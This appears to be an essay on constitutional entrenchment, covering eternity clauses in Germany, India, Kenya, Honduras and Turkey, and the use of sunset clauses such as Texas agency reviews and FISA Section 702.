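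Courts have sometimes enforced a rule that restricts its own repeal. In 1929 the parliament of New South Wales passed a law requiring a referendum to abolish its upper house or to repeal the referendum requirement itself. A new government soon tried to do both without a referendum. The Privy Council in London, then the highest court for Australian cases, ruled against the government in 1932. The ruling relied on a British statute that required colonial legislatures to follow the procedures set by their existing laws, so it didn't settle what a fully sovereign parliament could do.

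Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002) that American legislatures should be free to bind their successors, as long as they respect the constitution. They find no convincing basis in the constitution's text for the traditional prohibition. They also point out that legislatures already restrict their successors when they borrow money or sign contracts, and that an entrenched promise can be useful. For example, a company might build a power station only if it trusts that the next legislature won't double its taxes.

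In a 2003 reply to Posner and Vermeule, John Roberts (a law professor, not the Chief Justice) and Erwin Chemerinsky defended the traditional view that each new Congress has the full power to legislate. Their objection fits the American constitution well, because Article V already provides a way to entrench a rule and requires far more agreement than an ordinary statute does. Posner and Vermeule are right that a large debt may restrict a later legislature more than an entrenched tax rule would. But the later legislature can still decide how to pay the debt, whereas an entrenched statute removes its legal power to decide at all.

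A party that expects to lose the next election would gain the most from entrenchment. If 51 members of a chamber of 100 can pass a law that takes 67 votes to repeal, their opponents could win 66 seats at the next election and still be unable to repeal it. In *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003), John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport argue that a legislature should entrench a law only by the same supermajority that it requires for repeal. This rule would stop the 51 members, but it would not have stopped Fidesz, which had two-thirds of the seats and used its control of the electoral rules to keep them.

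### Guarding some rules more heavily than others

A constitution can give its amendment procedure more protection than its other provisions. South Africa's constitution does this in three tiers. Most amendments need two-thirds of the National Assembly, or 267 of its 400 members. Changes to the bill of rights also need the support of six of the nine provinces. Changing the founding values takes six provinces and three-quarters of the Assembly, or 300 members. Changing that requirement takes the same support, so 267 members can't lower the threshold first and then change the founding values. The council of nine's eight-vote rule for irreversible changes would need the same protection. Otherwise, six members could repeal the rule and then make such a change themselves.

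The top tier should also cover the rules for gaining and keeping power, especially those on elections, term limits and the appointment of constitutional judges. Fidesz weakened Hungary's two-thirds requirement by changing the electoral law, and Bukele's allies weakened El Salvador's term limits by replacing judges. Bakó would require a referendum to approve electoral laws and the consent of local governments to any removal of their powers. If Hungary doesn't adopt a more proportional electoral system, she would also raise the majority needed to appoint constitutional judges to perhaps four-fifths. Requiring approval from outside parliament is the most useful of these proposals, because a party can't obtain that approval by winning a disproportionate share of seats.

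Delay might protect the amendment procedure with fewer drawbacks than a very high threshold. If a change to the procedure took effect only after the next election, the politicians who made it couldn't be sure of benefiting from it. A well-intentioned reform would be delayed by a few years, but a small minority couldn't block it permanently. Voters would have to see the proposal before a fair election, as they do in Norway but did not in El Salvador in 2024.

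Tiers can also protect the wrong things. In 1776, Maryland required an extra two-thirds vote to alter provisions that favoured its Eastern Shore, whose delegates had enough power in the convention to demand it. The German duchy of Mecklenburg-Schwerin adopted a constitution in 1849 that took away much of the Grand Duke's power, but his remaining rights and the amendment rules could change only with his consent. Founders bargain over what goes into the top tier, and the strongest may get their own privileges included. A court usually decides which tier a disputed change belongs to, which makes control of the court even more valuable.

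Mistakes in the top tier are the hardest to correct. Canada requires all ten provinces to agree to any change in its amendment procedure, while most other amendments need only seven provinces with half the population. In 1987 the prime minister and the provincial premiers agreed on the Meech Lake Accord, which would have recognised Quebec as a distinct society. The accord would also have changed the amendment procedure, so the whole package needed unanimity. By the deadline in June 1990, eight provinces had ratified it, enough to pass most of its contents separately. The accord failed because Manitoba and Newfoundland, with about 6 per cent of Canada's people, had not.

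## Clauses that can never be amended

An unamendable clause, also called an eternity clause, cannot be changed even by unanimous agreement. It is therefore stricter than Canada's amendment procedure, which the ten provinces could all agree to change. France's constitution has a typical eternity clause: "The republican form of government shall not be the object of any amendment."

Yaniv Roznai examined 742 national constitutions written since 1789 and found that 212 of them, or 28 per cent, had an unamendable clause at some point (reported in Botelho 2019, *Constitutional Narcissism on the Couch of Psychoanalysis*). These clauses have become much more common. They appear in 17 per cent of the constitutions enacted before 1945, 27 per cent of those from 1945 to 1988, and 53 per cent of those from 1989 to 2013 (Roznai 2017, *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*). *Eternity Clause*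 (Witkowski and Serowaniec 2021) finds them in 59 of the 193 written constitutions in force.

Many of these clauses protect values that democracies share, such as human rights, the rule of law and republican government. Others protect something specific to one country, such as the state religion in Iran, secularism in Turkey or the official language in Algeria. Founders often adopt these clauses while making peace or replacing a dictatorship. *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making* (Suteu, 2017) describes them as guarantees of a hard-fought political deal, which each side wants to stop the other from undoing.

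Some unamendable clauses are so vague that it is unclear what they cover. ConstitutionNet's *Limitations to constitutional amendments* warns that a ban on violating a constitution's "principles and spirit" may create more uncertainty than stability. Article 121 of Norway's constitution contains such a ban, but it has not stopped the Storting from voting on whether to abolish the monarchy.

### A text needs a court

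An unamendable clause restrains politicians only if somebody can challenge an amendment, a court will hear the case and officials will obey the ruling. In Germany, the federal government, a state government or a quarter of the Bundestag's members can ask the Federal Constitutional Court to review an amendment, and citizens can file a complaint with the court if the amendment affects their basic rights. If the court finds a violation, it declares the amendment void and officials continue to apply the old text.

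France's constitution forbids amending the republican form of government, but no French court will enforce the ban. In 2003 the Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation, held that it had no power to review constitutional amendments. An amendment to restore the monarchy would face plenty of political opposition, but the courts would not block it.

The most important change to Portugal's unamendable clauses was never challenged in its constitutional court. The 1976 constitution, written two years after a left-wing revolution, contained one of the world's longest lists of unamendable principles, including collective ownership of the means of production. Legislators removed this outdated commitment in 1989 despite the prohibition, and Botelho notes that politicians, scholars and judges raised no major objection.

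This was a version of the double amendment that British judges discussed in the hunting case. Drafters can guard against it by making the clause protect itself from amendment, but most have not done so. Roznai would treat every unamendable clause as protecting itself even without that wording, since otherwise it would mean almost nothing, and he regards double amendment as a "fraud upon the constitution". Even a self-protecting clause covers only amendments to the existing constitution. As Witkowski and Serowaniec point out, the old constitution does not bind people who write a new one.

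### Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law

The best-known unamendable clause, in Germany's Basic Law, is a response to the Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. The German parliament had passed the act by the two-thirds majority required for a constitutional amendment. The drafters of the Basic Law wanted to make sure that nobody could again abolish democracy by following the rules.

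Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law prohibits amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the principle that the states take part in legislation, or "the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20". Article 1 guarantees human dignity. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic, social and federal state and provides that the people exercise their authority through elections and separate legislative, executive and judicial bodies. The prohibition covers principles, and the wording of most articles can still be changed. It also doesn't protect any particular state, and three of the original states merged in 1952.

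The Constitutional Court has read the clause narrowly. In 1968 parliament amended the guarantee of private communications to let the authorities tap telephones without ever telling the people concerned. The amendment also replaced review by the courts with review by a body appointed by parliament. In 1970 the court upheld it by five votes to three. The majority held that Article 79(3) bars parliament from abandoning the basic principles but lets it modify them for good reasons, as long as the change fits within the system. The dissenting judges thought that secret surveillance with no recourse to a court violated human dignity.

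In 2004 the court reviewed a constitutional amendment that parliament had passed to let police bug private homes. Two judges would have declared the amendment void, but the majority upheld it by interpreting it to exclude the most intimate part of private life. The court then struck down much of the ordinary law that put the amendment into effect. The unamendable clause therefore narrowed the amendment's meaning, although the text stood.

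Germans had amended the Basic Law more than fifty times by 2019, according to Botelho, and in its first 75 years the court never struck down an amendment for violating Article 79(3). The clause may have deterred politicians from proposing worse amendments, or perhaps no party with two-thirds of parliament wanted to. The court's narrow reading of the clause at least kept it from blocking ordinary reforms.

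The court has also kept the protected principles open to debate. In 2017 it refused to ban the neo-Nazi National Democratic Party because the party had no realistic prospect of achieving its aims. The same judgment, as Suteu (2024) explains in *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy*, limited bans to parties that attack a core of dignity, democracy and the rule of law. This core is smaller than what Article 79(3) protects. A German party may therefore campaign for a monarchy or a centralised state, which free democracies can have, even though parliament could not introduce either by amendment. This is sensible, though critics found it puzzling, because people who may argue against a permanent rule can at least discover that they no longer want it.

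To change a provision that Germany's Basic Law protects from amendment, Germans would need a new constitution. Article 146 provides that the Basic Law will lapse when a constitution "freely adopted by the German people" takes effect. It doesn't specify who would call a vote, who would draft the text or what majority would be enough.

### How Indian judges created a limit

India's constitution has no unamendable clause. Parliament can amend most of it with two-thirds of the votes cast in each house, if those votes are also a majority of all the house's members. Some changes also need the approval of half the states. In 1973 the Supreme Court nevertheless held that Parliament may not use this power to destroy the constitution's "basic structure".

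The case began when Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, challenged the state's land reforms. It became a test of amendments that Indira Gandhi's government had used to claim the power to change any part of the constitution, including the fundamental rights. The thirteen judges split seven to six. The majority accepted that Parliament could amend every article, but only if the constitution kept its identity.

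Roznai traces part of the argument to the German scholar Dietrich Conrad, who compared a constitution to a building. Conrad argued that a body created by the constitution cannot remove the "fundamental pillars supporting its constitutional authority". Justice Khanna, whose opinion decided the case, quoted the sentence. Conrad later remarked that the image almost had the force of an argument by itself. But it is only an image, and a judge can't use it to determine which parts of a constitution are pillars.

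The doctrine was easier to defend in the next two confrontations. In June 1975 a court found Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice and annulled her election to Parliament. She declared a state of emergency, and Parliament amended the constitution to stop courts from hearing disputes about a prime minister's election. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the amendment, although it upheld her election under electoral laws that Parliament had changed retroactively. In 1976 Parliament tried to abolish the doctrine with an amendment declaring that its amending power had no limits and that no court could review its constitutional amendments. The Supreme Court struck this down in 1980, reasoning that the limits on Parliament's amending power were part of the basic structure, so Parliament could not use that power to remove them.

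Supporters of hunting later made much the same argument in Britain and lost. The Indian judges had more reason to worry, since the government had jailed opponents and censored newspapers during the emergency. But by 1980, voters had removed Indira Gandhi in the 1977 election and the new Parliament had repealed many of the emergency amendments. The voters did as much as the judges to restore democracy, and they could do so because Gandhi had held the election.

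Other courts have adopted similar limits. *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendment* (Sijoria, 2018) compares India's doctrine with those of Colombia and Benin. In 2006 Benin's legislators amended the constitution to extend their own terms from four years to five, and the Constitutional Court annulled the change. In 2010 Colombia's court stopped a referendum that would have let President Álvaro Uribe run for a third term. Uribe was very popular, but he accepted the ruling and left office that August.

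### Kenya relies on a referendum instead

Kenya's courts at first applied the Indian doctrine but finally rejected it. President Uhuru Kenyatta and his former rival Raila Odinga had proposed a long list of amendments, known as the Building Bridges Initiative, which would have created the post of prime minister and added 70 constituencies. In May 2021 the High Court held that the amendments would alter the constitution's basic structure, and that Kenyans could make such a change only through civic education, public consultation, a constituent assembly and a referendum, in that order. The Court of Appeal agreed that the doctrine applied.

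In March 2022 six of the seven judges on Kenya's Supreme Court held that the basic structure doctrine, which puts a constitution's core features beyond the ordinary amendment process, did not apply in Kenya. The constitution lists ten subjects, including the bill of rights, the president's term and the independence of judges, that cannot be changed without a referendum. The proposal has to win a majority of the votes, and turnout has to reach a fifth of registered voters in at least half the counties. The majority saw no need to add a further procedure that the constitution did not contain.

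The court still blocked the amendments. The constitution lets citizens propose changes by collecting a million signatures, and the judges found that the president had unlawfully started this initiative himself. Because an ordinary procedural rule was enough to stop him, the judges did not have to make any subject permanently unamendable.

The difference between India and Kenya comes largely from who can amend the constitution. In India, a party with a large majority in parliament can often do so without consulting voters, so judges had reason to look for another check, whereas in Kenya voters already provided one.

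### Honduras and the ban on re-election

Unamendable term limits have faced more severe tests than most unamendable clauses, because the people with the strongest reason to evade them hold power. Honduras protected its limit especially strictly. Article 374 of its 1982 constitution prohibited amending the ban on presidential re-election or Article 374 itself. Under Article 239, any official who proposed changing the ban would lose office at once and could not hold another for ten years.

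In 2009 Honduran President Manuel Zelaya planned a poll on whether to elect an assembly to write a new constitution. His opponents accused him of wanting to stay in power, which he denied. On 28 June soldiers took him from his home and flew him to Costa Rica. Defenders of the coup argued that he had automatically forfeited the presidency under Article 239, although no court had tried him.

Six years later, judges ended the same ban on re-election without a struggle. In December 2012 the Honduran Congress, led by Juan Orlando Hernández, had dismissed four of the five judges of the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber. Hernández became president in 2014. On 22 April 2015 the new judges held that the ban could no longer apply because it violated the rights to free expression and political participation. Hernández won a second term in 2017, in an election so irregular that the Organization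 of American States called for a new one. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that indefinite re-election is not a human right.

The prohibition on amendments made no difference because the judges did not amend anything. Unamendable clauses generally have this weakness. They leave informal change as the only option, which gives people who want change more reason to seek control of the judges who interpret the clauses. El Salvador's ban on changing its re-election rules failed in the same way after Bukele's allies replaced the judges there.

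ConstitutionNet names two other countries with unamendable term limits, Niger and Mauritania. In 2009 Niger's president, Mamadou Tandja, wanted to stay beyond his second term. The Constitutional Court ruled against him, so he dissolved the court and had voters approve a new constitution in a referendum that the opposition boycotted. The army overthrew him in February 2010. Mauritania's limit held when Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz, a general who had taken power in a coup, left office in 2019 after two terms, although some of his supporters wanted him to stay.

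Four countries are too few to estimate how often such clauses work. But Uribe left office in 2010 although Colombia's constitution had no unamendable clause, while Hernández stayed in office in Honduras despite an exceptionally strict one. Independent judges and a president willing to obey them seem to matter more than the text. The text matters even less against a foreign army. Suteu cites Ukraine, whose constitution prohibits any amendment that would violate the country's territorial integrity. The clause did not stop Russia from seizing Crimea in 2014.

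### The slave trade until 1808

One of the earliest unamendable clauses protected the slave trade. Article I of the United States Constitution barred Congress from prohibiting the importation of slaves before 1808. Article V made that provision unamendable until the same year, along with a rule about direct taxes that helped shield slaveholders from heavy taxation.

The delegates reached this arrangement by bargaining. A committee had suggested protecting the slave trade until 1800, and South Carolina's Charles Cotesworth Pinckney proposed 1808 instead. Madison objected that 20 years would "produce all the mischief that can be apprehended from the liberty to import slaves", but lost the vote. Near the end of the convention, John Rutledge of South Carolina refused to accept an amendment procedure that would let states without slaves alter these provisions, so the delegates added the temporary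 ban on amending them.

In March 1807, President Jefferson signed a law that prohibited importing slaves from 1 January 1808, the earliest date the Constitution allowed. The constitutional protection of the trade had lasted just under 19 years from the start of the new government, almost exactly the term Jefferson had once calculated for all laws. In the last four years of that protection, traders landed about 40,000 captives in South Carolina.

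The clause was still wicked, but its end date limited how long it could obstruct reform. The same article also guarantees every state an equal vote in the Senate unless the state consents to lose it, and this guarantee has no end date. California now has about 68 times as many people as Wyoming but the same number of senators.

In 1861, Congress approved the proposed Corwin Amendment, which would have prohibited any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states. It was a last attempt to keep the southern states in the Union. A few states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant.

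### Roznai's defence

Roznai argues that the Corwin Amendment could not have bound anyone for long. He relies on a distinction that the French writer Emmanuel Sieyès drew on the eve of the 1789 revolution, between constituent power and constituted powers. A nation uses its constituent power to make a constitution, which then creates the constituted powers, such as parliaments and courts. The nation can make any constitution it likes, but these bodies have only the powers it gives them.

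People who amend a constitution write constitutional law, as its founders did, but they act under rules the founders laid down. Roznai calls the amendment power a secondary constituent power and compares its holders to trustees, who manage property for someone else on terms they did not set.

This comparison implies that amenders must obey any unamendable clause the founders wrote. It also implies that they must respect unwritten limits, because people who entrust a body with amending a constitution have not authorised it to destroy the constitution or replace its basic principles. An unamendable clause that amenders add, like Corwin's, does not bind later amenders, because they hold the same power. And no clause can bind the people, who may always make a new constitution.

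The account explains how an amendment can be unconstitutional, but its moral force depends on who the founders were. If the delegates of 1787 had permanently protected slavery, it would have required later amenders to respect their decision. Slaves and most women had no vote on that constitution. Roznai acknowledges that foreign powers imposed or shaped some constitutions, including those of Japan and Germany after 1945. It is unclear why a later parliament, elected by everyone, should count as the mere agent of such founders.

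The step from delegation to unwritten limits is also doubtful. A person can give an agent full authority, and founders who wrote no unamendable clause may have meant to do the same. Stone, in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments*, a reply to Roznai's book of the same name, argues that this kind of reasoning cannot fully justify the limits Roznai defends. Where an amendment needs a referendum, as amendments on the main subjects do in Kenya, the people vote on it themselves, so the contrast between the people and their agents nearly disappears.

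The most serious problem for revisability is that the people have no known procedure for using the power that Roznai leaves them. He argues that unamendable clauses invite the people to act, but somebody has to organise the vote, draft the text and count the ballots. A constitution could solve this by letting parliament call a separately elected convention, with the same majority that an amendment requires. Without some such route, people can change an unamendable rule only by reinterpreting it, ignoring it or overthrowing the constitution. Roznai's *Necrocracy or Democracy?* lists the danger of encouraging revolution among the main objections to unamendability, along with its conflict with democracy and the complaint that it strengthens the "dead hand" of the past.

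### Fixing outcomes and protecting the means of change

The dead-hand complaint is Jefferson's objection that one generation has no right to bind the next. Law & Liberty's *There's No Such Thing as a Constitutional Free Lunch* replies that every constitution binds people to past decisions, and that a fair critic should ask instead whether the document is too hard to change. This is a reasonable defence of a two-thirds rule, but not of an unamendable clause, which is as hard to change as a rule can be.

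A better defence of unamendable clauses depends on what they protect. Some fix an outcome, such as collective ownership, an official language or a state religion. Others protect the ways people change outcomes, chiefly elections, free speech and the power to amend. One proposal for governing AGI relies on the same distinction, since it would entrench only protections against lock-in.

Holmes's reply to Jefferson, that binding one generation may protect the next, applies to elections but not to an official language. If founders make the choice of official language unamendable, every later generation loses that choice and gains no power in return. A strict follower of Jefferson could still object that the generation barred from abolishing elections never consented to the restriction. But that generation could not get its successors' consent to abolish elections either, and they would lose more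 from abolition than it loses by being bound.

Jefferson's objection therefore mostly doesn't apply to clauses that protect the means of change, but part of it still does, because somebody has to define those means. If a precise clause required an elected parliament with a four-year term, later generations could not replace it with an assembly chosen by lot. A general clause protecting "democracy" would allow such experiments, but judges would then decide what democracy requires.

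The Czech Republic shows how badly an unamendable clause can work. Its constitution prohibits changes to the "essential requirements for a democratic state governed by the rule of law". In 2009 the government fell, and nearly all parties wanted an early election. The constitutional procedure for dissolving parliament was slow, so legislators passed a one-off amendment to shorten their own terms, as they had in 1998. The vote was 172 to 9 in the lower house and 56 to 8 in the Senate. This time a member who stood to lose his seat filed a complaint, and the Constitutional Court struck the amendment down weeks before polling day. It held that a rule for a single occasion was not a genuine constitutional law and violated the essential requirements.

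Suteu doubts that Czech democracy was in any danger. She notes that a parliament that shortens its own term is much less likely to be abusing its power than one that extends it. The case in Benin had involved an extension. The Czech court used a clause protecting democracy to postpone an election that almost every elected politician wanted. Voters had to wait until May 2010, by which time the Social Democrats, who had been leading the polls, had lost much of their support.

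Some unamendable clauses partly protect democracy and partly restrict what voters can choose. A term limit stops a president from using the office to rig later elections, but it also stops voters from re-electing someone they like. Federalism may help opposition parties survive in the regions, though a centralised country can be just as democratic. A clause protecting human dignity is easier to defend, because a government that may treat some people as less than citizens can also deny them the vote.

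### Suteu's criticism and the last word

Suteu objects that even clauses written to protect democracy can protect a party's hold on power or the majority's idea of who belongs to the nation. Her main example is Turkey, where the unamendable provisions make the state democratic but also secular, indivisible and Turkish-speaking. Turkish courts banned 27 parties between 1961 and 2019, many of them Kurdish. In 1993 the Constitutional Court dissolved one of these, the People's Labour Party, treating its calls for Kurdish political and cultural rights as a threat to national unity. In 1998 it banned the Welfare Party, an Islamist party that had recently led the government, for threatening secularism.

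A law can ban parties without an unamendable clause, and much of the legal basis for Turkey's bans came from ordinary laws. But judges took the clause to mean that certain questions were closed, and the people most likely to reopen them were minorities and religious voters. The bans also failed to achieve their aim. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party, which grew out of the banned Islamist movement, has governed since 2002, and Suteu suggests that closing debate on religion and the state may have made religion a stronger political cause.

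Her criticism applies best to clauses about identity. Under such a clause, a citizen who dislikes the official definition of the nation can't hope to change it by persuading others. The criticism is weaker against the German approach, which lets parties campaign against protected principles unless they attack the core of democracy.

Her other examples concern judges, whom even a well-drafted clause does little to restrain. Turkey's constitution allows the Constitutional Court to review amendments only for errors of form. In 2008, 411 of the 550 members of parliament voted for amendments intended to let women wear headscarves at university. The court struck them down as a threat to secularism. It reasoned that parliament had no power to propose an amendment that conflicted with an unamendable provision, so the defect was one of form. The court thereby removed the limit on its own power of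 review, and nobody could appeal its decision.

Courts have also used the doctrine to defend their own position. In 2014 India's Parliament almost unanimously passed an amendment that would have given politicians and public figures a part in choosing senior judges, and more than half the states ratified it. The Supreme Court struck it down four to one in 2015, preserving a system in which senior judges largely select their successors. In January 2024 Israel's Supreme Court voted eight to seven to annul a Basic Law amendment that stopped courts from overturning government decisions as unreasonable. Both courts had serious arguments, since a government that controls the judges can get round most other limits, but they were also ruling on how much power judges should have.

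Roznai replies that judges who enforce limits on amendment are defending the people's power against the people's own agents, and that the people can still overrule the court by making a new constitution. The strength of this reply depends on how well the procedure for making a new constitution works. Kenya's arrangement is better in this respect, because voters can approve a change to any part of the constitution, and judges check only whether the proposers followed the rules.

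A referendum is a weak safeguard for elections if the government proposing to abolish them controls the press and the count. Niger's voters approved President Tandja's new constitution after he had dissolved the constitutional court. A constitution could require two referendums on such a change, with a regular parliamentary election between them, so that a government would have to win an election before it could abolish them.

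## Sunset clauses and what happens at expiry

A sunset clause ends a law unless legislators renew it, which is nearly the opposite of what an unamendable clause does. In the spring of 1789, a few months before Jefferson proposed that all laws should expire, Madison persuaded the first Congress to put an end date on a tax on imports. Madison rejected Jefferson's general rule the following year, but he thought a tax law of unlimited duration offended republican principles, as Gersen recounts in *Temporary Legislation* (2007).

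### How a sunset moves the burden of action

Suppose a parliament has two chambers of 100 members each, and a bill needs a simple majority in both. A law has 55 supporters in the first chamber and 45 in the second. Every member votes, and nobody changes their mind.

Suppose a legislature has two chambers of 100 members each, and a law is supported by 55 members of the first chamber and 45 of the second, exactly half of the total. If the law is permanent, its opponents have to pass a repeal bill through both chambers. They lose the vote in the first, so the law survives. If the law has a sunset clause, its supporters have to pass a renewal bill through both chambers. They lose the vote in the second, so the law expires.

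| Majority for the law | Permanent law | Law with a sunset clause |
|---|---|---|
| In both chambers | Survives | Survives |
| In one chamber only | Survives | Ends |
| In neither chamber | Ends | Ends |

When each chamber decides by majority vote, a sunset clause changes whether a law survives only if the chambers disagree. Disagreement becomes more likely as more bodies have to consent. If each body independently has an even chance of supporting the law, two bodies disagree half the time. Adding a president with a veto raises the chance of disagreement to three-quarters. Real figures would be lower, because the same party often controls several bodies. A sunset clause can also change whether a law survives in a single chamber with a supermajority rule, such as the United States Senate, which usually needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate on a bill.

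According to Gersen, Elbridge Gerry, a member of the first Congress, argued in 1789 that without an end date for the import tax, the president or a single house could block its repeal.

In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic guns, known as assault weapons, for ten years. Opponents needed a new law to end the ban early. The House voted 239 to 173 for repeal in March 1996, but the Senate never took up the bill, so the ban stayed. In 2004 supporters needed a new law to extend the ban. The Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a ten-year extension to another gun bill, then rejected the whole bill, and the House never voted on an extension. The ban expired that September, although neither chamber had voted that year to end it.

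Legislators deciding whether to renew a temporary law have to compare it with the permanent policy that would apply if it expired. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal therefore depends on whether key legislators find that permanent policy acceptable. A legislator content with the old law can refuse to renew the temporary one or demand something in return, while one who finds the old law intolerable will accept almost any renewal. In 2004, opponents of the US assault weapons ban were happy with the gun laws that would remain, so they had no reason to compromise.

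### What a drafter has to decide

The shorter a law's term, the more often it has to survive a vote. Suppose a law has a 90 per cent chance of renewal each time. With a 12-year term, it needs five renewals to last more than 60 years and has a 59 per cent chance of getting them all. With a five-year term, it needs twelve and has a 28 per cent chance. But a short term may end before anyone knows whether the law works, and a long one may have little effect at first. Gersen expects interest groups to treat a ten-year law as permanent until the end date approaches. A suitable term also depends on how quickly the law's subject changes, which favours short terms for laws about AI.

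Some drafters fit the term to the electoral calendar. Canada's constitution lets legislatures override certain rights for five years at a time. No Canadian parliament may sit longer than that, so voters get an election before each renewal.

A sunset clause works badly if the people who benefit from a power can renew it themselves. An American national emergency lapses after a year unless the president continues it, and presidents have a strong incentive to do so. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. The German Enabling Act of 1933 was due to expire on 1 April 1937. By then Hitler had banned every other party, and the Nazi parliament renewed his powers.

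Drafters can also ask someone independent to assess the law before the vote. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier suggests that university law centres could evaluate AI laws against criteria written in advance. He warns that legislators may promise a faithful review to win over a bill's opponents, then make the law permanent when the political mood changes.

The vote needed for renewal can rise over time. In South Africa, a state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. A majority of members can extend it once, for up to three months, but each further extension needs 60 per cent, which makes a long emergency harder to sustain. The same threshold would be dangerous for a law that protects people, because 41 per cent of members could end the protection by refusing to renew it.

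The default at expiry is what happens if nobody acts. An earlier law may come back into force, another body may take over the work, or the activity may become unregulated. Drafters can add a transition period, which reduces the risk of the interregnum that Madison feared but also lets legislators postpone a decision. If the institution continues even when nobody acts, the clause functions as a scheduled review.

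A sunset clause in an ordinary law has no special protection, so any coalition that can pass a bill can move the expiry date or delete the clause.

### When waiting for information is worth the cost

Gersen, a legal scholar, observes that temporary and permanent laws differ only in their default. He doubts that a temporary law must take more political effort just because legislators have to pass it repeatedly. It may be easier to pass the first time, since its opponents have less to lose, and they have little reason to fight for repeal when the law will soon expire anyway. The total effort could be higher or lower, but more of it falls on later legislators.

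The main benefit he sees is information. Legislators who decide again after five years may know things that nobody knew at the start. Whether that justifies a sunset clause depends on how likely the original decision was to be wrong, and on how well the legislators use what they learn. One way to put Gersen's argument in symbols is that a sunset clause is worthwhile if

*q* × (*s* − *r*) × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *e* × *G* + *C*

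Here *q* is the chance that the law is harmful, and *H* is the harm it would do if it continued past the expiry date. Legislators end a harmful law with probability *s* if it has a sunset clause and with probability *r* if they have to repeal it. A good law lapses by mistake with probability *e*, and the benefit lost is *G*. *C* is the extra cost of deciding again. For simplicity, the formula assumes that nobody repeals a good permanent law.

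With invented figures of *s* = 0.8, *r* = 0.2, *e* = 0.1, *H* = *G* = 100 and *C* = 2, a sunset clause is worthwhile if the law has more than a 17 per cent chance of being harmful. If three in ten good laws lapse by mistake instead of one in ten, that threshold rises to 36 per cent. In this example, the risk of losing a good law matters much more than the cost of holding another vote.

Gersen thinks temporary laws are most useful against newly recognised dangers, because uncertainty is high and frightened voters demand action. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave the government new surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act but set many of them to expire at the end of 2005. It renewed most of them in March 2006 after an intense debate. A sunset clause postpones the long-term decision until some of the fear may have passed.

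Waiting also has to produce information that legislators can trust. If a tax break lasts two years, firms may rush to use it before it ends, making it look more effective than a permanent one would be. If a law requires expensive new equipment, firms may delay buying it, hoping the law will lapse, and the law will look like a failure. Legislators could then renew the tax break and drop the equipment rule when they should have done the reverse. Gersen therefore expects temporary laws to work better when the new information comes from outside the law, such as from scientific research.

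Legislators may also ignore what they learn. Congress kept renewing a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. Yet it let a tax exemption for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. Gersen found no general pattern of automatic renewal or termination, but he relied on examples because nobody had done a comprehensive study. Kysar (2011) is more sceptical. She argues in *Lasting Legislation* that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. If she is right, the gap between *s* and *r* is small, and the case for most sunset clauses fails.

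### Colorado and Texas

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about half the US states followed. Reformers thought government agencies outlived their purpose because nobody had to justify keeping them. In its first round of reviews, Colorado examined 13 bodies and abolished three, including the commission that regulated boxing, though the state began regulating boxing again in 2000.

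Texas has had its sunset system since 1977, and the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes how it works. State law sets a date on which each agency will be abolished unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, usually for another 12 years. Before that date, the agency evaluates itself, and the commission's staff publish a report that first addresses whether the state still needs the agency. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, then holds hearings and votes on recommendations. If no bill passes, the agency may spend up to a year winding down. The commission has 134 bodies on its schedule and expects to review about 22 every two years. A few, such as river authorities and agencies created by the state constitution, go through the review but can't be abolished this way.

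According to the commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, Texas has abolished 42 agencies and programmes since 1977 and merged or transferred another 54. At the current pace, there would have been more than 500 reviews over that period, so roughly one in twelve would have ended in abolition. The rate has not risen recently, as *The Texas Sunset Review Process* (Mulverhill, 2017) put the number abolished at 38, only four fewer than the latest count.

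These figures don't show whether the reviews were worth doing. Agencies that survive often have to accept changes, and the prospect of a review may improve their behaviour. But some of the abolished bodies might have been abolished anyway. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi guessed in 1982 that state sunset laws had removed only trivial regulations that legislators would have repealed without them. Gersen notes that general sunset laws soon fell out of favour because reviews were expensive and their benefits uncertain.

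The Texas deadlines have also given politicians something to bargain with. In 2009 the legislature adjourned without continuing several agencies, including the transport department, and the governor had to call a special session to save them. In 2017 Dan Patrick, who presided over the state senate, held back a bill to continue the board that licenses doctors, although nobody had seriously proposed to stop licensing them. He wanted a special session so that he could pass other measures, including restrictions on which toilets transgender people could use. The governor called one, and legislators continued the board but did not pass the toilet restrictions.

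Because a bill to continue a vital agency has to pass, lobbyists try to add their own proposals to it. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that special interests have used sunset bills to expand government. It proposes removing the "must pass" provision and having the commission concentrate on abolition. That would reduce the lobbying, but it would also give up the chance to repair an agency that the state needs.

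### Section 702 expires and the surveillance continues

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act was renewed for years and then expired. It let American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. Instead, a special court approved the general procedures for up to a year at a time. The agencies also collected messages that Americans exchanged with those targets, and the FBI could search them without a warrant.

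A sunset clause forces legislators to reopen a law, but they may expand the powers it grants as well as restrict them. Congress enacted Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702* counts more than 50 reforms in the 2024 renewal, and Congress wrote into law the FBI's internal rules for approving searches. Reported FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, though the FBI had begun tightening its rules before the renewal. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, testified that the true number may be much higher because the FBI failed to track all its searches. She also objected that the renewal had greatly widened the range of companies the government could compel to help.

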